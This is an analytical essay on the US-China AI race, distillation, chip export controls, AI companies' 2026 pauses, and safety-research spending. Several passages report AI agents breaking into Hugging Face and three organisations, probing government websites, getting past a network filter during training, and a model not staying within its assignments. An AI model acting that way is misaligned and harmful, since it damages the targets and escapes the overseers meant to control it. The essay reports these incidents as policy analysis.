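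Other estimates are lower. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Developers can train on published questions, sometimes without meaning to.

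Late in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* forecast that new limits on chips and copying would put China up to nine months behind. At the time, the best American model scored 65 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, and the best Chinese model scored 47. Earlier, in the autumn, Inc. Russia had reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind on test scores. The tests differ, and any estimate also jumps when one country releases a strong model.

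All these figures show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that how long China will need to reach today's American level is a separate question that requires a forecast. The figures also count only released models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

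### What China gains by following

ChinaTalk uses the term "drafting" for everything Chinese developers gain by staying a few months behind American ones. The term comes from cycling, where riding close behind someone reduces wind resistance and makes it much easier to keep up. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is the best-known example of these gains.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, saves a follower a great deal of compute. American developers improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways to solve a problem and learns from the attempts that work. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* says American developers now use more than half of their compute for this and similar techniques, up from 5 percent in early 2024. A follower can skip much of this search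 by training on the solutions it produced. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The experiment shows how well distillation can work, but because DeepSeek used its own model, it doesn't show how much Chinese developers have gained from American ones.

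Chinese companies do seem to use distillation. Anthropic says five of them collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, although several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. Followers also benefit from the leader's work in other ways. They know which research ideas have already worked, and can buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of what the leader paid a few months earlier. They can also read published research, hire people who know the leader's methods, or steal secrets.

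### The calculation behind the 13 months

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese developers catch up. According to ChinaTalk, it starts by putting the leading American developers' compute at about 16 times that of their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments to estimate that distillation narrows that gap by about 6.5 months.

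Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute advantage is worth 3.25 months. If *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, the lead without distillation is

*lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(R)*

Distillation makes up for two doublings in the number of chips, so 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That leaves the United States with a lead of 6.5 months, close to the seven months that Epoch AI measured.

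The match is reassuring, but it can't show that distillation is responsible, because better algorithms, stolen secrets or any other advantage worth six months would produce the same gap. The result also depends heavily on the compute ratio. Just Security cites a 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent, a ratio of about 5. With that ratio, the formula gives a lead of under eight months, which leaves almost nothing for distillation to explain. The institute's ratio is probably better here because it compares leading developers, whereas the Federal Reserve compared countries. Still, nobody outside the companies knows the ratio precisely.

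Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. But someone of the same name co-wrote the institute's August report, so this may not be independent confirmation. That report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), recommends that the government tighten chip controls and help companies fight distillation.

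*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues against such estimates. It says that American outputs give a model a good start in learning to reason but aren't the main source of Chinese progress, and that cutting them off would slow China little. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looks at what Chinese companies apparently used Claude for and finds the likely benefit very mixed. ChinaTalk, by contrast, suggests that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it.

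Anthropic says its latest defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, although it doubts the effect will last. It expects the defences to reduce its revenue by perhaps 5 to 7 percent. If the defences hold and Chinese models still keep pace through 2027, the estimate of 6.5 months is too high.

### Limiting what American developers can use

The United States could slow down by limiting the compute that its developers use for capability research. If they permanently lost half of it, their compute advantage over Chinese developers would fall from 16 times to 8 times, and their lead without drafting would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If drafting still recovered half of the lead, Chinese developers would be about five months behind instead of 6.5.

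Halving American compute would set developers back only about three months, because progress depends on how many times compute doubles. After that one-time loss, they would advance as before, provided that their compute kept growing. A limit that stopped the growth would set them back much further. If American compute stood still while Chinese compute tripled every year, as the world's total has done, the sixteenfold American advantage would disappear in about two and a half years.

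A government could also restrict methods, for example by limiting the use of AI to automate AI research. If this slowed American progress by a third and China kept its pace, the United States would lose four months of its lead each year, so a lead of 6.5 months would last about 20 months. If drafting always recovered half of the remaining lead, Chinese developers would slow down too as they ran out of American advances to follow, and the lead would last a little over three years.

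Chinese developers can't overtake American developers just by copying their work. They would have to find new methods themselves and pay for the experiments, with fewer chips than the Americans have. That makes the last month of an American lead harder to close than the first.

### Holding finished models back

The United States could instead let developers keep building but make them test each finished model for longer before release. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside the companies. But a longer wait would also deprive Chinese developers of new models to learn from.

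Suppose American developers release each model as soon as they finish it, and Chinese developers stay 6.5 months behind the newest release. If the Americans hold back every model for six months, the newest model that anyone can copy is six months old. Chinese developers fall 12.5 months behind the best American model, although they are still only 6.5 months behind the best released one. Their own compute should keep the gap from growing beyond 13 months.

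If Chinese developers don't need American models, however, they would keep advancing at the same speed during the six-month wait, and the lead in released models would shrink to half a month. The table compares the policies under both assumptions after their effects have settled.

| What American developers do | American lead if drafting recovers half of it | American lead if drafting doesn't matter |
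|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Give up half of their research compute | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Give up three quarters of it | 3.3 months | None |
| Hold each finished model for six months | 12.5 months in-house, 6.5 in released models | 6.5 months in-house, 0.5 in released models |

Release delays therefore look better for American security than limits on compute, since they don't reduce the in-house lead under either assumption. They do reduce American developers' sales, although ChinaTalk argues that customers wouldn't necessarily turn to Chinese models instead. If new defences stop most distillation, delaying releases would add less to the lead, and limits on compute would carry less risk of China catching up.

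But delaying a release doesn't address dangers that arise before it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on unreleased models. Longer delays would also keep more of the best AI hidden inside a few companies, making it harder for Beijing to tell whether the Americans were being careful or racing in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such hidden progress makes it harder for rivals to slow down together.

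### Would isolation make China more inventive?

Some people in China think copying holds their country back. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, said distilling Claude could at best help the company keep closing the gap but would hardly let it surpass Claude. If he is right, an American slowdown or a block on distillation could push more Chinese developers into original research.

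Chinese AI developers are capable of inventing new methods. Chan described several Chinese inventions to a congressional committee in April 2026, including a DeepSeek method that reduces the compute and memory a model needs to process long texts. Other Chinese developers have adopted it. A shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to look for such savings.

Chinese developers publish many of their inventions, so Americans can use them too. According to ChinaTalk's summary, Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to find better algorithms faster, because testing ideas also takes compute. Isolation would deprive Chinese developers of knowledge about what works for others. Epoch AI notes that such knowledge helped several companies follow OpenAI's o1 so quickly. So isolation would probably make Chinese research more original but slower for at least a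 few years. The longer-term effect is much less certain.

### A lead in use

China could also gain more from AI than the United States even with weaker models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models that are a year or two behind while putting them into robots, drones and factories faster than the United States does. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, also treats the spread of AI through the economy as a part of the competition separate from model performance and compute.

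Chinese models are already popular with programmers abroad. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers to hundreds of models, were built by Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most of the money went to other models, though. Closed models, whose owners don't let anyone download them, took 96 percent of the revenue there between May and September 2025.

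This objection matters when choosing a policy. Limiting research compute could speed up the use of American AI by freeing chips to serve customers. But a six-month wait before release would keep the newest models from American hospitals and factories as well as from Chinese developers.

### What export controls have done

Export controls are the best available test of how China's AI industry responds to a rule, because the United States has enforced some of them for years. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chip-making machines to China. The United States began to restrict AI chips themselves in 2022, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, and in December 2024 it added the very fast memory those chips need.

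American export controls on chips had gaps. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticises American officials for taking months to act on warnings, which let Chinese companies keep buying chips suited to running models. Smugglers brought other chips into China. Chinese companies could also legally rent Nvidia's best chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, and 80,000 Hours calls this their largest source of American compute.

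The United States then loosened some restrictions and tightened others. In January 2026 it approved sales of Nvidia's H200, one of the company's top chips, to China, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying them in order to protect Chinese chip makers. Later in the year, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting compute to Chinese companies. Data centres in the region now have spare capacity, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it has fewer advanced chips.

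### Evidence that the controls slow China

Zhipu's delay is the most direct evidence that a rule has changed the pace of Chinese development, but only one press report supports it, and a company can have several reasons to postpone a model. Trade figures are clearer evidence that enforcement can work. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent.

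Losing American chips would probably reduce China's total compute substantially. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the United States produces about 50 times as much AI compute as China but has only 16 times as much. China makes up most of the difference with American chips, which will supply about two thirds of its AI compute by the end of 2027. If it lost all of them, its compute would fall to a third and the American advantage would rise to 48 times. By the formula above, that is a lead of about 18 months without drafting, or nine if drafting recovered half of it. *2028*, an essay Anthropic published in May 2026, claims that closing the gaps in the chip rules and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would gain from such a policy, but the arithmetic makes its range believable. The lead would take years to grow that large, since China would keep the chips it already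 has.

Strong Chinese models don't prove that chip export controls have failed. RAND explains that a chip shortage affects a whole industry more than any single training run. A company with few chips can still put most of them into one good model, but it will have fewer left for experiments and customers.

China is constrained by spending as well as chips. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), Goldman Sachs expects five large American companies to spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related equipment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for four large Chinese companies. If compute were proportional to spending, the American advantage would be about 7.5 times even without export controls, which the formula converts to a nine-month lead before drafting. The controls therefore explain only part of the 13 months.

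### Evidence that they speed up self-sufficiency

A company that can't rely on American chips has good reason to help build an alternative. DeepSeek is moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend line. In September 2026 the two Chinese companies announced joint work on programming tools for Ascend, and DeepSeek published part of the code for others to use. Software is one of the main reasons developers stay with Nvidia, so each tool that works on Huawei's chips makes it easier for other companies to switch.

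Chinese chips are still much weaker than American ones. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, so Huawei would need about 25 chips to match one of Nvidia's. Huawei also struggles to make enough chips, and only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026 used memory made in China.

Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that lifting the controls wouldn't stop the move to Chinese chips. The government discouraged purchases when the United States was willing to sell, which is hard to explain if China wants its own chips only because it can't buy foreign ones. The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to accept inferior chips, but the state would have promoted a domestic industry anyway.

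The rules meant to limit China's compute have also increased the use of American models as a substitute for it. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that the shortage of chips and good data led some Chinese developers to distil Claude instead of building what they needed themselves.

The evidence that export controls slow China now is better than the evidence that they will help it catch up later. According to Astral Codex Ten, Chinese planners expect to need about ten years to match American chip production. If that is roughly right, export controls could protect an American lead during a slowdown of a year or two, but would help much less during one that lasted into the late 2030s.

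### If China slowed down too

If both countries agreed to halve the compute they use for capability research, each would lose about three months of progress, and the United States would still use 16 times as much as China. The United States could then slow down for as long as the agreement lasted without using up its lead. It could even stop increasing its compute if China agreed to do the same, whereas stopping alone would eliminate its compute advantage within two and a half years.

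By the same arithmetic, Beijing has a reason to refuse, because an agreement that kept the compute ratio at 16 would keep China in second place. Its government has asked the United States to remove trade barriers, so it might want chips in return for agreeing. Each doubling of Chinese compute would take 3.25 months off the American lead, before accounting for drafting, so a generous offer of chips would leave the United States with less protection if China broke the agreement.

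Neither side could rely on release dates to check on the other, because both could keep stronger models in-house. Fist and colleagues want the two governments to use their AI dialogue to prepare ways of verifying what happens inside data centres. Until those exist, the United States could still slow down alone by a few months' worth of progress. Chinese developers would probably slow somewhat too, because they would have fewer American advances to follow.

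## Do AI companies slow down on their own?

OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training or releases several times in 2026, although no law required them to. Yet that February, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The safeguards had to become stricter as models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability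 level.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of these industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main reason is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stopped and the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the leading models.

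In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) added practical reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the models posed little risk, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Evidence like this was unlikely to persuade rivals or governments to act, especially when the US government cared more about growth and competitiveness. Future models would also need some safeguards that no company could provide alone. Anthropic cites RAND's view that nobody can currently protect a model from the most capable government hackers.

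The main argument is weaker for a leader than for a follower, because a leader can pause for a while and still be ahead. This fits Semafor's report that, under its new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But Anthropic withdrew its earlier promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up, as the company acknowledged.

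Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, and outsiders must review some of them. It also publishes safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding. One threshold in its policy is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's plan for that point includes security projects, detailed logs and alignment tests, but no pause. Anthropic may be near that threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Because METR made a different comparison, its estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

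### The delays of 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos, then its most capable model, from February to June. In April it called the model too dangerous for the public, according to Tech Trenches, a blog that is sceptical of the company's motives. Dario Amodei wrote in October that waiting had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". During the delay, Anthropic sold other models, including Opus 4.7, and could still work on Mythos's successors.

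OpenAI made its first pauses after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. By 7 August, Reuters reported, the company had suspended any internal work on its next model, Astra, that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. Six days after restarting that run, it began supplying GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

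In July, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations. At the end of August, it disclosed in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much wider pause in work on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, so the company itself would decide how long the pause lasted.

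On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assignments in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI researchers had raised concerns. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No particular incident prompted the delay. WPXI reports that he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with safety progress by then. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that research continues on a smaller scale while staff work on alignment and on protecting the model from theft. Anthropic also postponed some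 launches and the full internal use of an advanced model, but it had already given customers new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop stronger ones. It may use the model for safety research during that time. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research, and that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone who would check those decisions.

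### What did the delay cost?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, to $106.45, but this is poor evidence that investors reward caution. MSCI, whose stock indexes many funds track, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, so those funds had to buy the shares regardless of the delay. According to Tech Trenches, the shares were up about 7 percent in the morning, when the delay became news. More than half of the rise came later, which is consistent with buying by index funds but doesn't prove it.

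In its October prospectus, Anthropic had already disclosed that it was putting off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the model from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The company warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. If this was the same delay, as Tech Trenches assumes, investors knew about most of it before they bought shares in the offering.

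The rise was also too large for the delay to explain. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so a gain of $14.57 a share added roughly $260 billion to its value, nearly four times its annualized third-quarter sales. At most, the share price suggests that investors didn't expect a six-week delay to do serious damage. Learning more would require a delay that surprised investors on a day without other important news.

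The delay might still cost Anthropic a lot of revenue later, because its sales depend on frequent releases. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If sales would otherwise keep growing by about 45 percent a quarter, roughly their third-quarter rate, and the delay set all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16 percent lower than without the delay. The real loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and use spare chips to serve customers, but it would be larger if a rival took the lead in the meantime. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

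### A call to slow down together

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a large group of agents could get out of control. He feared that more capable agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast.

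Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would seek an understanding with China. His essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies.

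Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk broadly agreed with Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Alberto adds in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown.

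Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. According to ETV Bharat, he said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first with restricted access. Customers therefore saw little sign of a slowdown, though these releases don't contradict the proposal, which allows companies to keep training and selling models if they take enough time to make them safe.

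### Competition law

A company can legally delay its own model, but agreeing with rivals to delay could break American competition law. If the largest car makers agreed to postpone their new models for a year, they could save on development and keep charging full price for the old ones. AI developers that agreed to train more slowly might gain in the same way, even if they did it for safety. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements, could apply, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection.

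Amodei therefore wants the government to mediate or at least permit the talks. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, told the companies to stop pretending they need the law suspended "so you can form a cartel", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

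The suspicion that a company proposes a slowdown for its own benefit has some merit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays in front. Il Foglio sees a familiar tactic, in which a company accepts a costly rule and then asks the state to impose it on competitors. Amodei denies that his proposal is about commercial advantage. An antitrust waiver could limit the danger by covering only safety standards and the pace of training, and excluding any discussion of prices or customers. The suspicion also has little force against a company that slows down alone, since it gives its rivals time to catch up.

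### Why rivals can't trust each other's pauses

Even with the government's permission, a developer would need to know that its rivals had really slowed down. Outsiders could check only part of what OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026.

| Delay | What outsiders could check | What only the company knew |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, February to June | METR tested an early version in March, and the public couldn't use the model | Whether it was ready for release in February |
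| OpenAI's August pause | METR investigated the break-in that preceded it | Which training stopped, and for how long |
| OpenAI's September pause | Some of the incidents that preceded it | What work continued, and what would justify resuming |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether OpenAI released it | The full results of its internal tests |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The disclosure in its prospectus | The original start date, and when training really begins |

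The prospectus is stronger evidence than a blog post because a false statement in it carries legal risk. But a rival can't learn from it whether Anthropic will start training in January.

Evaluators working inside AI companies could check whether each company keeps a promise to slow down, but the first attempt shows how difficult this is. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. thezvi thinks developers have not given evaluators as much access as employees have because they want to protect their intellectual property. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want to see the details that Anthropic has most reason to hide from it. If an evaluator reported only whether a company had kept its promise, rivals would have to trust the evaluator.

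Critics doubt the evaluators' independence too. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that one of METR's funders was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Payments of that size give Accenture a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic.

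Developers may sincerely promise to slow down and still not do it because they distrust each other. If each will pause only after the others have, nobody goes first. Anthropic's delays in 2026 avoided this problem because they didn't depend on its rivals' actions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced the November delay and proposed a federal law, Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. thezvi would like him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

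### Conscience or convenience?

On a generous reading, the companies restrain themselves when they can see a danger. Nearly every delay followed an accident, a worrying test result or a judgement that a model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI widened its September pause within days of an agent's escape. If this reading is right, good testing and incident reports matter a great deal, because developers can't respond to a danger they haven't noticed.

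On a less generous reading, AI companies slow down only when it does little harm to their business or helps it. Most of the delays lasted weeks, and the companies went on selling their existing models. Anthropic withheld Mythos for much longer, but it had a lead of several months at the time, and the race model of Armstrong and colleagues also predicts more caution when a developer is ahead. By Amodei's own account, caution helps a developer hire, and other developers copy it for that reason. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in those practices.

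OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case to explain as convenience. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 less than a week before the news, and Artificial Analysis ranked it above GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up a chance to answer a rival that had just moved ahead. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a faulty product. A bank that asks an agent to check its accounts doesn't want it to start moving money, and another break-in could have brought OpenAI lawsuits and stricter laws. The decision is good evidence that a developer will hold back a model whose faults would hurt its customers and itself, but weaker evidence that it would do so if the harm would fall almost entirely on other people.

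January may provide a better test. If a rival releases a stronger model before then and Anthropic still extends its delay because the safety work is unfinished, commercial advantage would be a poor explanation for the delay. If Anthropic starts training on schedule, outsiders will need an evaluator's account of the safety work to tell whether the company had finished it or went ahead for fear of falling behind.

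## How much goes to safety research now, and what would raise it?

By most measures, safety work gets between 1 and 6 percent of the resources that go into AI research. The measures count different things (chips, people, papers or grants), and each leaves out a good deal.

### Compute and staff

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, gives figures on how the company divides its compute. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because work that advanced safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. The week may also have been unusual, since one large training run could change the shares.

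Press accounts disagree about what a second figure measures. Soni reports that safety's share rose to 12 percent in research done by AI itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) interprets the 12 percent as the share of research compute used by AI-driven research on any subject.

Anthropic's compute bill was running at about $40 billion a year in the third quarter. If two thirds of that went to research, as in the first half of the year, safety's six percent share was still worth roughly $1.6 billion a year. But compute is an imperfect measure of effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. For example, a researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers for signs of deception uses hardly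 any compute.

Counting people gives a similar share. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3 percent, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. The firm counted generously and included fellows on temporary contracts, but it probably missed some people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, though none gave its own number. Anthropic, where Glass.ai found 119 safety staff, said safety work was part of all its key teams. The 11,000 also include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who work on safety must be higher than 3 percent.

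### Papers and grants

Academic papers are easier to count. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2 percent of AI research concerned safety, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The share was 5 percent among papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, and 1 percent for China. The observatory used a broad definition of safety that includes work on bias. These data are old, and the number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022.

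Published papers are a poor guide to how much of frontier developers' work goes to safety. The companies publish many of their safety results but keep most of their methods for building stronger models secret, so safety's share of a developer's publications probably overstates its share of the work. Comparing developers by this share is also misleading, because Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research on other sciences, which lowers safety's share of its papers.

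Grants for outside researchers are small by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, runs a fund for alignment research that had reached £27 million by February 2026. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, planned to spend about $40 million on a 2025 call for technical safety proposals. Each sum would cover little more than a week of Anthropic's safety compute, though each organisation's total safety budget is larger.

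Two much larger sums exist, but neither is reserved for safety research. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", without setting a deadline or saying how it would divide the money. Dario Amodei has pointed to what thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* calls Anthropic's recent "5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund". If that means 5 percent of the company, it was worth about $75 billion at the offer price.

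### What became of OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team never got the compute it was promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune (2024). It received far less, from a regular compute budget that OpenAI revised every quarter. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips, according to Quartz. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of compute at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, but they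 agree with one another.

The pledge was also worth much less than it sounded. One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. Both would be shares of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, and a pledge keeps its value as a company grows only if it is a share of current compute. If OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and its total then quadrupled every year, roughly the rate Epoch AI estimates, the team would get 20 units a year on the more generous reading. That would be 20 percent of OpenAI's compute in the first year, 5 percent in the second, and only 0.3 percent in the fourth, when the company would have 6,400 units.

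### The proposal for one third

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Anthropic's 6 percent is less than a fifth of that. At the company's third-quarter rate of spending, devoting a third of its research compute to safety would cost almost $9 billion a year, compared with the $1.6 billion it spends now.

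The comparison is rough because Bengio and colleagues meant budgets, which include salaries, and because "ethical use" is a wider category than safety research. Anthropic would also come closer to a third if it counted work that serves both purposes. The one-third figure is a judgement about priorities and wasn't reached by weighing the cost of safety research against the harm it would prevent.

### How much would be worth spending?

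*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) bases its estimate on the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life when they decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. If that risk is spread over the next two decades, the United States could justify spending 5 percent of its GDP every year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works.

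Jones checks this reasoning against Covid, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In his fuller model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

The answer depends heavily on two unknown numbers. The table scales Jones's figure of 5 percent up and down to show the most that would be worth paying each year, as a share of GDP.

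| Risk of death from AI over 20 years | Spending removes all of it | Spending removes half | Spending removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.75% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 15% | 7.5% | 1.5% |

Even these are upper limits. If the first $50 billion a year halved the risk and the next $250 billion did not reduce it further, the country should spend only $50 billion, even though halving a 1 percent risk would be worth far more.

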